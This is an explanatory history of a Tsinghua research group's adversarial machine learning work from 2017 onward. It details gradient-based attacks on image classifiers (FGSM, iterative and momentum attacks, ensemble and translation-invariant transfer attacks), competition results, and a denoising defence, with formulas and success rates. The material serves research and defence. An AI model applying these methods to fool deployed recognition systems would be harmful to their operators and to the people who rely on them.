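# Tsinghua's adversarial machine learning research and its spin-off company RealAI, 2017–2026

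## Adversarial examples and the Tsinghua group that studied them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine learning models fail under deliberate attack. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing has worked on it since 2017, when its team won all three tracks of a competition on attacks and defences at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Members of the group later built robustness benchmarks, attacked face recognition systems and worked on the safety training of language models. RealAI, a company spun out of the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2018, sold AI security products over the same years. Researchers disagree about whether skill at attacking and defending image classifiers helps much in making language models safe, and the group's history is useful evidence on that question.

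Most of that history concerns the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term to neural network research in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to a row of unrelated photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich".

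The best-known illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that names the object in a photograph, labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint, noise-like pattern that changed pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looked like the same panda, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

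### Why small changes are enough

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every change raises the total. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the total rises by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each number by only 0.007 raises the total by about 10.5.

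Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes because its effects on the classifier mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Heavy random noise made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share a weakness with linear models because designers build them from nearly linear components to make them easier to train. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from this idea worked on many models and needed little computation. The account is popular but not settled. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so the strict form of the theory predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same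 region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. That rules out the strict form, but a looser one is probably true: the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to small changes in the input, is a good enough guide for an attacker even where the network is not linear.

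### The rules an attacker plays by

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace the panda with a gibbon, so researchers fix a perturbation budget. Most of the Tsinghua work uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value:

$$\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image, x* the altered one and ε the budget. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept the budget to 16 or less on the 0–255 scale in most of their experiments, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

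The budget limits how much an attacker may change an input, which is convenient for researchers, but real attackers can ignore it. Someone who wants to get past a face scanner can wear strange glasses, for example. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this setting is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. However, a model that passes the bounded test can still be easy to fool in the real world.

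Attacks also differ in their aim. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker has chosen, which is harder. The difference matters on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many similar categories, where a non-targeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the model and see its answers. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, still uses these terms to organise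 its taxonomy of attacks.

A black-box attack without queries is possible because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example computed on one model often fools another. The attacker can train or download a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on six small digit classifiers and found that examples made for one model caused error rates of 2% to 87.1% on the others, depending on the pair. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), a paper by the Tsinghua group, attributes transfer to different models learning similar boundaries between classes.

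### Two attacks from before 2017

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to nudge each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full budget ε. The attack needs one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

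One large step assumes that the gradient at the original image still points the right way at the edge of the budget. Kurakin and his two co-authors dropped that assumption in 2016 and took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

$$x_0^* = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y))\}$$

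The step size α is smaller than ε, and the Clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. In their experiments, α was 1 on the 0–255 scale, and they used 20 steps when ε was 16. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

Taking more steps makes a white-box attack much stronger, but the resulting examples usually transfer less well to other models. Dong and colleagues found this when they computed examples on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and tested them on that model and three others. The figures are the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

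| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |

Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four models as the source, and the pattern held in ten of the twelve pairs of source and target. I-FGSM transferred better in the other two. They attribute the result in the ten pairs to overfitting. The iterative attack climbs to a peak of the loss that is specific to the source model, while the single step follows a direction that several models share. The group's momentum attack, which won the attack tracks of the competition, was a way around this trade-off.

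### Defences, and how to tell whether one works

The most popular defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right label for the altered images. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

The inner part finds the worst perturbation δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss it causes. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as FGSM or an iterative version of it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with FGSM, which reduced its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. When the FGSM-trained model made a mistake,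 its average confidence was still 81.4%.

A model with a low error rate against the attack used in training may still be vulnerable. It may have learned to resist only that attack, which Kurakin and Goodfellow's competition report lists among the known drawbacks of adversarial training. It may also have learned gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker because they are close to zero, random or pointing the wrong way, while the boundaries between its classes hardly move. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them by attacking a substitute model and transferring the result.

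In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for attacks.

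Masking gave little protection against one of their techniques. Suppose a defence cleans every image with a filter before the classifier sees it, and the filter has no usable gradient. The filter's output must look almost the same as its input, or it would ruin ordinary photographs. The attacker therefore runs the filter normally in the forward direction, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, which were tested without any adversarial training that their designers had added. Adversarial training with an iterative attack, one of the two methods that did not rely on masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

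An attack of this kind, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues treat it as central to any evaluation, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A designer may keep a key secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, but may not rely on hiding the method. Existing attacks are a poor substitute for adaptive ones because their inventors tuned them against earlier defences. Designers also bear the heavier burden of proof, since they have to show that no successful attack exists and a critic needs to find only one. In practice, the closest they can come to showing this is to try seriously to break their own defence.

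Many designers did not try to break their own defences, or did not try hard enough. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later adaptive attacks bypassed more than 50 published defences. Any claim of robustness from this period, including the Tsinghua group's, is therefore about as strong as the attacks used to test it.

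### The group in 2017

The most important people in the early work were the senior researchers Jun Zhu, Hang Su, Bo Zhang and Xiaolin Hu, and the students Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao and Tianyu Pang. Zhu led the machine learning group TSAIL, from which the competition team took its name, and was the corresponding author on the momentum paper.

The six Tsinghua authors on that paper are everyone named above except Zhang. It lists all six under the Department of Computer Science and Technology, the Tsinghua Lab of Brain and Intelligence, and the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology (BNRist). The seventh author, Jianguo Li, worked at Intel Labs China. The competition report adds another Tsinghua author, Ming Liang, omits Su, and lists only the department. Zhang, a professor in the same department, is not an author on either paper.

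The shared affiliations don't show which students worked under Zhu and which under Hu, but Dong's Tsinghua University staff page, *Yinpeng DONG*, lists Zhu as his doctoral adviser. Dong finished his bachelor's degree only in 2017, the year of the competition.

### Main dates, 2017–2026

- 2017: The TSAIL team wins the non-targeted attack, targeted attack and defence tracks at NIPS.
- February 2018: Athalye and colleagues publish their attacks on the ICLR defences.
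- July 2018: RealAI starts business.
- 2020: The group presents ARES, its benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers, at the computer vision conference CVPR.
- 2022: Dong completes his doctorate and stays at Tsinghua as a postdoctoral researcher.
- 2024: The group presents a classifier built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and MultiTrust, a benchmark for models that take both images and text.
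- 2025: Dong joins Tsinghua's College of AI in February, and he and his co-authors present a safety training method for language models at the machine learning conference ICML.
- 2026: *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, appears in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

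## 2017: the attack that won the NIPS competition

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it and have little reason to choose strong ones. In 2017, Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS in which independent teams attacked each other's defences. TSAIL won both attack tracks with a small change to the iterative attack I-FGSM. Researchers still use the modified attack as a baseline in 2026, although other methods now transfer far better between models.

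### How the competition worked

The organisers announced the competition in May 2017 and closed it on 1 October, after three optional practice rounds. Teams submitted programs to three tracks. In the non-targeted track, a program received a photograph and returned an altered version that was supposed to fool classifiers its designers had never seen. In the targeted track, it also received the specific wrong label that the classifiers were supposed to assign. In the defence track, the program was a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues count 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in the final round.

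The organisers wanted images that no team could have trained on, so they collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled these with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

The organisers split the secret images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The attack programs received the budget along with the images, and the organisers clipped any change that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, so attackers had to choose between using more source models and taking more steps.

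The organisers then ran every attack against every defence. Write D for the set of defences, A for the set of attacks and N for the number of images. Image I_k has the true label y_k and, in the targeted track, the target label t_k. The symbol # stands for the number of pairs of opponent and image that meet the condition in the braces. The scores were

$$\text{non-targeted attack } a: \quad \frac{\#\{(d,k) : d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\}}{|D| \cdot N}$$

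$$\text{targeted attack } a: \quad \frac{\#\{(d,k) : d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k\}}{|D| \cdot N}$$

$$\text{defence } d: \quad \frac{\#\{(a,k) : d(a(I_k)) = y_k\}}{|A| \cdot N}$$

An attack's score is therefore the share of its attempts that succeeded, averaged over all defences. Defences faced the targeted and non-targeted attacks together. Programs that crashed or ran out of time on some images did not count as opponents, so their failures did not affect anyone else's score. Dividing the winners' raw points by their scores shows that 105 defences and 145 attacks remained, so each attack made 525,000 attempts.

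### Adding momentum to the iterative attack

I-FGSM beats the one-step FGSM on the source model but usually transfers less well. Borrowing terms from model training, Dong and colleagues say that FGSM "underfits" the source model, because a single step is too crude for larger budgets, and that I-FGSM "overfits" it. By greedily following the latest gradient, I-FGSM can move the image into a small region where the source model makes a mistake but other models do not.

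TSAIL treated the computation of an adversarial example as a kind of training. The source models correspond to training data, and transfer to an unknown model corresponds to generalisation to new data. A better optimiser or more data can help a model generalise, and TSAIL used the equivalent of both. For the optimiser, it used momentum, a technique from the 1960s in which each step depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

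The result is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. It starts with a running sum g₀ of zero and repeats two updates T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = x_t^* + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, as in I-FGSM, and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong and colleagues added this division because the size of the gradient varies a lot from step to step, and a few large gradients could otherwise dominate the running sum. The attacker then multiplies the running sum by the decay factor μ, adds the normalised gradient, and moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the new sum. Setting α to ε/T keeps the total change within the budget. The method is identical to I-FGSM when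 μ is 0 and counts all past gradients equally when μ is 1.

A two-pixel picture shows the difference. Suppose μ is 1 and the normalised gradients at three successive steps are (0.6, 0.4), (−0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, −0.5). Moves are in units of α.

| Step | Normalised gradient | Move without momentum | Running sum | Move with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) |
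| 2 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (−1, +1) | (0.3, 1.1) | (+1, +1) |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (+1, −1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (+1, +1) |
| Net change | | (+1, +1) | | (+3, +3) |

Without momentum, the first pixel turns back at step 2 and the second at step 3, so each ends up one step from where it started. With momentum, the earlier gradients outweigh the brief reversals and each pixel moves three steps, which is the whole budget. (The example is simplified. In a real attack the two images would differ after step 2, and so would their gradients at step 3.)

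### Does momentum work for the reason its inventors gave?

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. When they computed examples on Inception v3, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8% on Inception v4, from 19.9% to 48.0% on Inception-ResNet v2, and from 16.2% to 35.6% on ResNet-152. The attack still fooled Inception v3 every time.

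They also found that as the number of steps grew from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, as one would expect if it overfits, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They tried decay factors between 0 and 2, and the attack transferred best at about 1. Momentum also made successive updates point in more similar directions. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) later reported, similarly, that gradients quickly become more consistent once momentum has built up over a few rounds.

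All of this fits the idea that momentum helps an attack escape from pockets, but Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possible explanation. An attack that keeps moving in the same direction changes the picture more, and larger changes may transfer better. In the two-pixel example, both methods stay within the same limit per pixel, but the momentum version makes a total change three times as large.

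Their additional experiments with a limit on the L2 norm (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images) do not distinguish between the explanations. Momentum also did better there, for example by 89.7% to 65.3% on Inception v3 when the other six models in the study served as sources. But every step in that experiment had a fixed length, so an attack that often changed direction would still finish closer to the original image. A fair test would compare perturbations of equal final size. The distinction matters for the claim that momentum finds weaknesses that models share, though it hardly matters to an attacker, since the rules allowed the larger change.

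### Attacking several models at once

TSAIL's equivalent of more training data was an ensemble, a group of source models that the attacker tries to fool together. An image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. Earlier researchers had already attacked ensembles by averaging the models' predicted probabilities. TSAIL averaged the logits instead, which are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities in its last step. For K models with logits l_k and weights w_k that add up to 1, the combined logits are

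$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

The attacker computes the loss from these combined logits and runs MI-FGSM as if there were only one model.

Logits show differences in a model's confidence that are hard to see in its probabilities. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but the gap between the two logits is about 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. The attacker can therefore see which models are still far from making a mistake. Dong and colleagues attacked three models at once by averaging their logits, probabilities or losses, and tested the result on a fourth. Averaging the logits gave the best transfer in all twelve comparisons, though often by only a few percentage points. With momentum and Inception v3 as the fourth model, the success rates were 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for probabilities and 81.9% for losses.

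Their figures also allow a rough comparison of how much momentum and the ensemble each contributed. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled Inception v3 when it was not one of the models used to generate them. The single-source results use Inception-ResNet v2, the model whose images transferred best to Inception v3.

| | One source model | Three source models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without momentum (I-FGSM) | 37.8 | 72.1 |
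| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 69.8 | 87.9 |

Momentum and the ensemble each nearly doubled the success rate on their own, and the ensemble raised it slightly more. Momentum adds about 16 percentage points when an attacker has three source models, compared with 32 when there is only one.

The three models in the study that had gone through ensemble adversarial training were harder to fool. In this defense, developers train a model on adversarial examples computed on other models as well as on itself. Examples computed on a single ordinary model fooled these three at most 26.1% of the time, even with momentum. Computing examples on six models together and testing them on the seventh raised the rates to between 23.3% and 40.3%. Dong and colleagues say they were the first to show that models trained this way are vulnerable to black-box attacks. However, two of the six source models had the same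 kind of training as the target, so the attacker already had access to similar models.

### The winning entry and its score

For the non-targeted track, TSAIL attacked eight models with ten steps and a decay factor of 1. Four were ordinary classifiers: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet (ResNet-152 in the momentum paper, ResNet-101 in the competition report). Three were the models with ensemble adversarial training, and the eighth was an Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training. The first seven each had a weight of 1/7.25, or about 14%, and the eighth had 0.25/7.25, or about 3%. A batch took a median of 423 of the 500 seconds allowed, which left little time for more models or steps.

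Kurakin and colleagues report these final scores:

| Track | TSAIL | Second place | Best baseline from the organisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-targeted attack | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 (FGSM) |
| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 (iterative attack, 20 steps) |

The gap between 0.346 and 0.782 can't be credited to momentum alone, because the baseline was a one-step attack and TSAIL's entry also used more steps and eight source models. The runner-up is a better comparison, and TSAIL beat it by about 2,500 successes out of 525,000 attempts. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won the attack tracks of a follow-up competition, write in *CAAD 2018* that most entrants in 2017 used iterative attacks on ensembles. They considered TSAIL's entry fairly typical apart from the momentum, which seemed to be what put it ahead.

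Each attack's success rate also varied widely between defences, which the average doesn't show. After the competition the organisers calculated a worst-case score for each non-targeted attack, its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. TSAIL's attack scored 0.136, while the runner-up, which had almost the same average, scored 0.341, the highest of the five leading attacks. Someone who had to break one particular system, and couldn't choose an easy one, might well have preferred the runner-up's program.

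The defence that held TSAIL's attack to 0.136 was almost certainly TSAIL's own denoiser, which won the third track. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the winning attack's official success rate against that denoiser as 13.6%.

### Input diversity, and a harder test of the winner

Five of the seven researchers behind that paper had made up the team that came second in the defence track. Their defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border before classification, which disrupted many adversarial perturbations. They then used the same operation in an attack. At each step, with a set probability, the attacker resizes and pads the current image before computing the gradient. The perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, so it is less likely to depend on quirks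 of the source model. Developers use data augmentation for a similar reason when they train a classifier on cropped or rotated copies of its training images.

Input diversity combines easily with momentum. Xie and colleagues generated adversarial examples on Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 15, and tested them on Inception v4. Plain iteration succeeded 14.8% of the time, input diversity 35.5%, momentum 36.6%, and both together 63.9%. When the attacker used six source models, input diversity alone did better than momentum alone against models with ensemble adversarial training. Against one of these target models, input diversity succeeded 36.3% of the time and momentum 22.8%.

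They also reran TSAIL's winning configuration, with and without their addition, against the top three defences and three of the organisers' baseline models. With the addition, the average success rate rose from 66.4% to 73.0%. This average is misleading because all three baseline models were in the ensemble that the attacks used as a source. Attacks on those models were therefore white-box, and every version succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results against the three competition defences are more informative, and the fourth column of figures averages only those.

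| Attack on the eight-model ensemble | TSAIL's defence | Second-placed defence | Third-placed defence | Average of these three | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain iteration | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| Momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% | 66.4% |
| Input diversity | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 68.1% |
| Both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% | 73.0% |

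The winning attack failed about two times in three against the best defences in the field. Momentum raised the success rate by nine points on average, but by less than one point against TSAIL's denoiser. Input diversity added nearly 16 more points. Even these results depended partly on a model the attackers already had, since the second-placed defence was built around a public model that was also in their ensemble.

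### Why the targeted attack hardly transferred

TSAIL changed the method slightly for the targeted track. It divided the gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm, and rounded the running sum to a whole number between −2 and 2, so that a pixel's value could stay the same or change by one or two units. It attacked two models for 40 steps when the budget was 4, and five models for 20 steps when the budget was larger.

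The team had seen no targeted examples transfer in its own tests, so it gave up on transfer and attacked a few public models that other teams were likely to use in their defences. It scored 0.402 mostly because it guessed well, and many defenders did build on those models. Every targeted attack in the competition had a worst-case score of 0, meaning that each one failed every time against at least one defence.

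More computing time would not have helped TSAIL's targeted attack fool models outside its ensemble. Sharma and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps with a perturbation limit of 32, twice the 2017 maximum. It produced the chosen label on 100% of images for Inception v3 and 96.4% for an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, both in the ensemble, but on only 0.52% for NASNet, an ordinary classifier outside it.

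When Sharma and colleagues added random resizing and padding, the rate rose to 71.5%. That still took 1,000 steps, but the time limit in the 2018 competition allowed only ten, and with ten steps the rate was below 1%. To raise it, they blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which spreads each value over its neighbours. Ten steps then gave 29.6% on NASNet, or 45.9% when combined with random resizing and padding. They said they did not understand why blurring worked so well.

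Targeted transfer was therefore possible, but momentum was the wrong method for it. It remains difficult against defended models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16 and 300 steps. One of the strongest, computed on ResNet-50, produced the chosen label 80.5% of the time on VGG-16, an ordinary network, but only 0.2% of the time on an adversarially trained model. A different attack reached 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, but only 19.7% on VGG-16.

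### The group's later transfer attacks

The Tsinghua researchers then looked for attacks that would transfer to defended models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended models rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary models do, so a perturbation designed on an ordinary model may miss the regions that matter to a defended one.

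Their translation-invariant attack looks for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image at once. If T_ij shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and w_ij is the weight of that copy, the attacker maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J(T_{ij}(x^*), y)$$

within the usual budget. Allowing shifts of up to ten pixels either way gives 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing 441 gradients at every step would be slow. The researchers found a shortcut. Image classifiers of this kind respond in nearly the same way when a picture moves by a few pixels, so the gradient for a shifted copy is close to the gradient for the original. The attacker can compute one gradient, shift it 441 ways and take the weighted average, which is the same as blurring it with a fixed filter W. In the one-step version the attack becomes

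$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x, y))$$

where the asterisk between W and the gradient stands for the blurring operation. The same change works in I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. With a Gaussian filter this is the operation that Sharma and his co-authors had used a few months earlier, now with a reason why it might help.

The group's best version fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, without any queries. One of the eight was the denoiser that had limited the 2017 attack to a 13.6% success rate. The blur improves the attack against defences but weakens it against undefended models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding the blur to MI-FGSM raised success from 13.3% to 32.3% against a diffusion-based defence and from 17.9% to 25.4% against the denoiser, but lowered it from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, an undefended model with a newer design called a vision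 transformer. The average over all the models hardly changed.

Also in 2019, members of the group combined transfer with queries. An attacker who can see only a model's answers can estimate its gradient by trying many small changes to the input, but this usually takes many queries. To reduce the guesswork, the attacker can use a substitute model's gradient as a first estimate, called a transfer prior, and correct it with queries. This method requires query access, which attackers in the competition did not have.

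The group returned to ensembles with the common-weakness attack, which it presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Averaging the logits helps an attacker find an image that fools all the source models, but the image may still sit in a narrow region of the loss for each of them. The newer method also looks for points where the loss is flat, so that a small difference between models matters less, and where the best solutions for the source models lie close together. The group later used this attack on chatbots that read images.

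In an independent test, Wang and colleagues ran eight ensemble attacks with the same four source models, a budget of 16 and ten steps. On the nine models and defences outside the ensemble, the common-weakness attack succeeded 43% of the time on average, against 52% for a plain ensemble attack with momentum. It did slightly better on two of the nine and worse on the other seven. The comparison shows that the method does not always improve on a plain ensemble, but it does not show that the idea is wrong, because ten steps may be too few for a method with more to optimise. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive ensemble methods, including this one, outperform plain ensembles, but in their own figures only one of the four methods they cite does so, by 0.3 points.

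### What momentum is worth today

The same benchmark gives the best recent measure of the effect of momentum alone. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps, then tested them on ResNet-50, seven other ordinary models and five defences. Momentum raised the average success rate from 27.7% to 38.3%. Without ResNet-50, which was fooled almost every time with or without momentum, the average rose from about 22% to about 33%.

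The benefit depends heavily on the target:

| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 (ordinary network) | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| Inception v3 (ordinary network) | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| TSAIL's 2017 denoiser | 5.9 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion-based defence | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7 | 40.6 |

On ordinary networks like those of 2017, momentum still helps about as much as Dong and colleagues originally reported, but it adds less than one point on the adversarially trained model. The high success rates in that row may include many images that needed no attack, because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success for the attacker, and adversarially trained models tend to make more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

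Later attacks perform much better than the 2017 attack. The best attack in the benchmark that changes only how the gradient is computed averages 77.5%, and the best that transforms the input averages 91.2%. Many of the stronger attacks still use momentum, and usually also average gradients from several nearby points or several versions of the image. Wang and colleagues use MI-FGSM as the default starting point for most of the other attacks they test. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes it as the foundation for later momentum methods. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that an adaptive version of MI-FGSM had a higher average success rate than the original on every model tested.

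Beating MI-FGSM is only a modest achievement, however, and some published successors fail to do it. In the benchmark, three later attacks that modify the gradient step average between 31.4% and 36.3%, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons with weak or outdated baselines. Research on attacks thus has a milder form of the problem that Google Brain set out to fix in research on defences.

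## 2017–2020: the group's early defences and how they were broken

TSAIL's winning entry in the defence track used a neural network to clean each image before classifying it. The entry classified 95.3% of the competition's adversarial images correctly, the best average of any entry. In April 2018, two outside researchers attacked the cleaning network and a classifier together, reducing accuracy to 0%. Tianyu Pang and colleagues at Tsinghua then published three more defences, which outsiders broke in 2020.

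### How the denoiser works

An obvious defence against adversarial images is to remove the noise that the attacker added. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) began with a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small code and rebuilds it. With the autoencoder in front of it, Inception v3 correctly classified only 58.3% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, down from 76.7%, probably because the code was too small to hold fine detail.

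They then used a U-net, a network shaped like the letter U. The layers on one side reduce the image to coarser and coarser maps, and the layers on the other side enlarge it again. Cross-connections carry fine detail directly between layers of the same size. The U-net also had an easier task, because it only had to predict the noise. If x* is the adversarial image and D_w is the U-net with weights w, the cleaned image is

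$$\hat{x} = x^* - D_w(x^*)$$

The group first trained the U-net to make the pixels of the cleaned image match the original. With a perturbation budget of 16, it removed over 60% of the noise from adversarial images computed on Inception v3, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% with no defence.

To find out why, they measured how far each layer l of the classifier was from its normal response:

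$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here x is the original image and f_l is the output of layer l. The cleaned image started out close to the original, but the difference grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was much larger than the difference caused by random noise, and nearly as large as it would have been without cleaning. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. A pixel-based loss treats all leftover noise alike, although the classifier is far more sensitive to some of it.

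They therefore replaced the pixel loss with the difference between the classifier's internal responses:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) keeps the classifier's weights fixed and trains only the denoiser. Its three variants differ in what the training compares. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 16. The attacks in the fourth column used Inception v3, alone or with two other models, and those in the last column used Inception v4, which was not part of training.

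| Defence | What the training compares | Unaltered images | Attacks using Inception v3 | Attacks using Inception v4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided | Pixels | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Feature-guided (FGD) | Last convolutional layer | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Logits-guided (LGD) | Logits | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Class-label-guided (CGD) | Predicted and correct labels | 74.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
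| Ensemble adversarial training | | 76.9 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

HGD also needed much less training than the adversarially trained model in the last row. It took fewer than 30 passes through 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 photographs, while that model had needed about 200 passes through 1.2 million photographs. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet.

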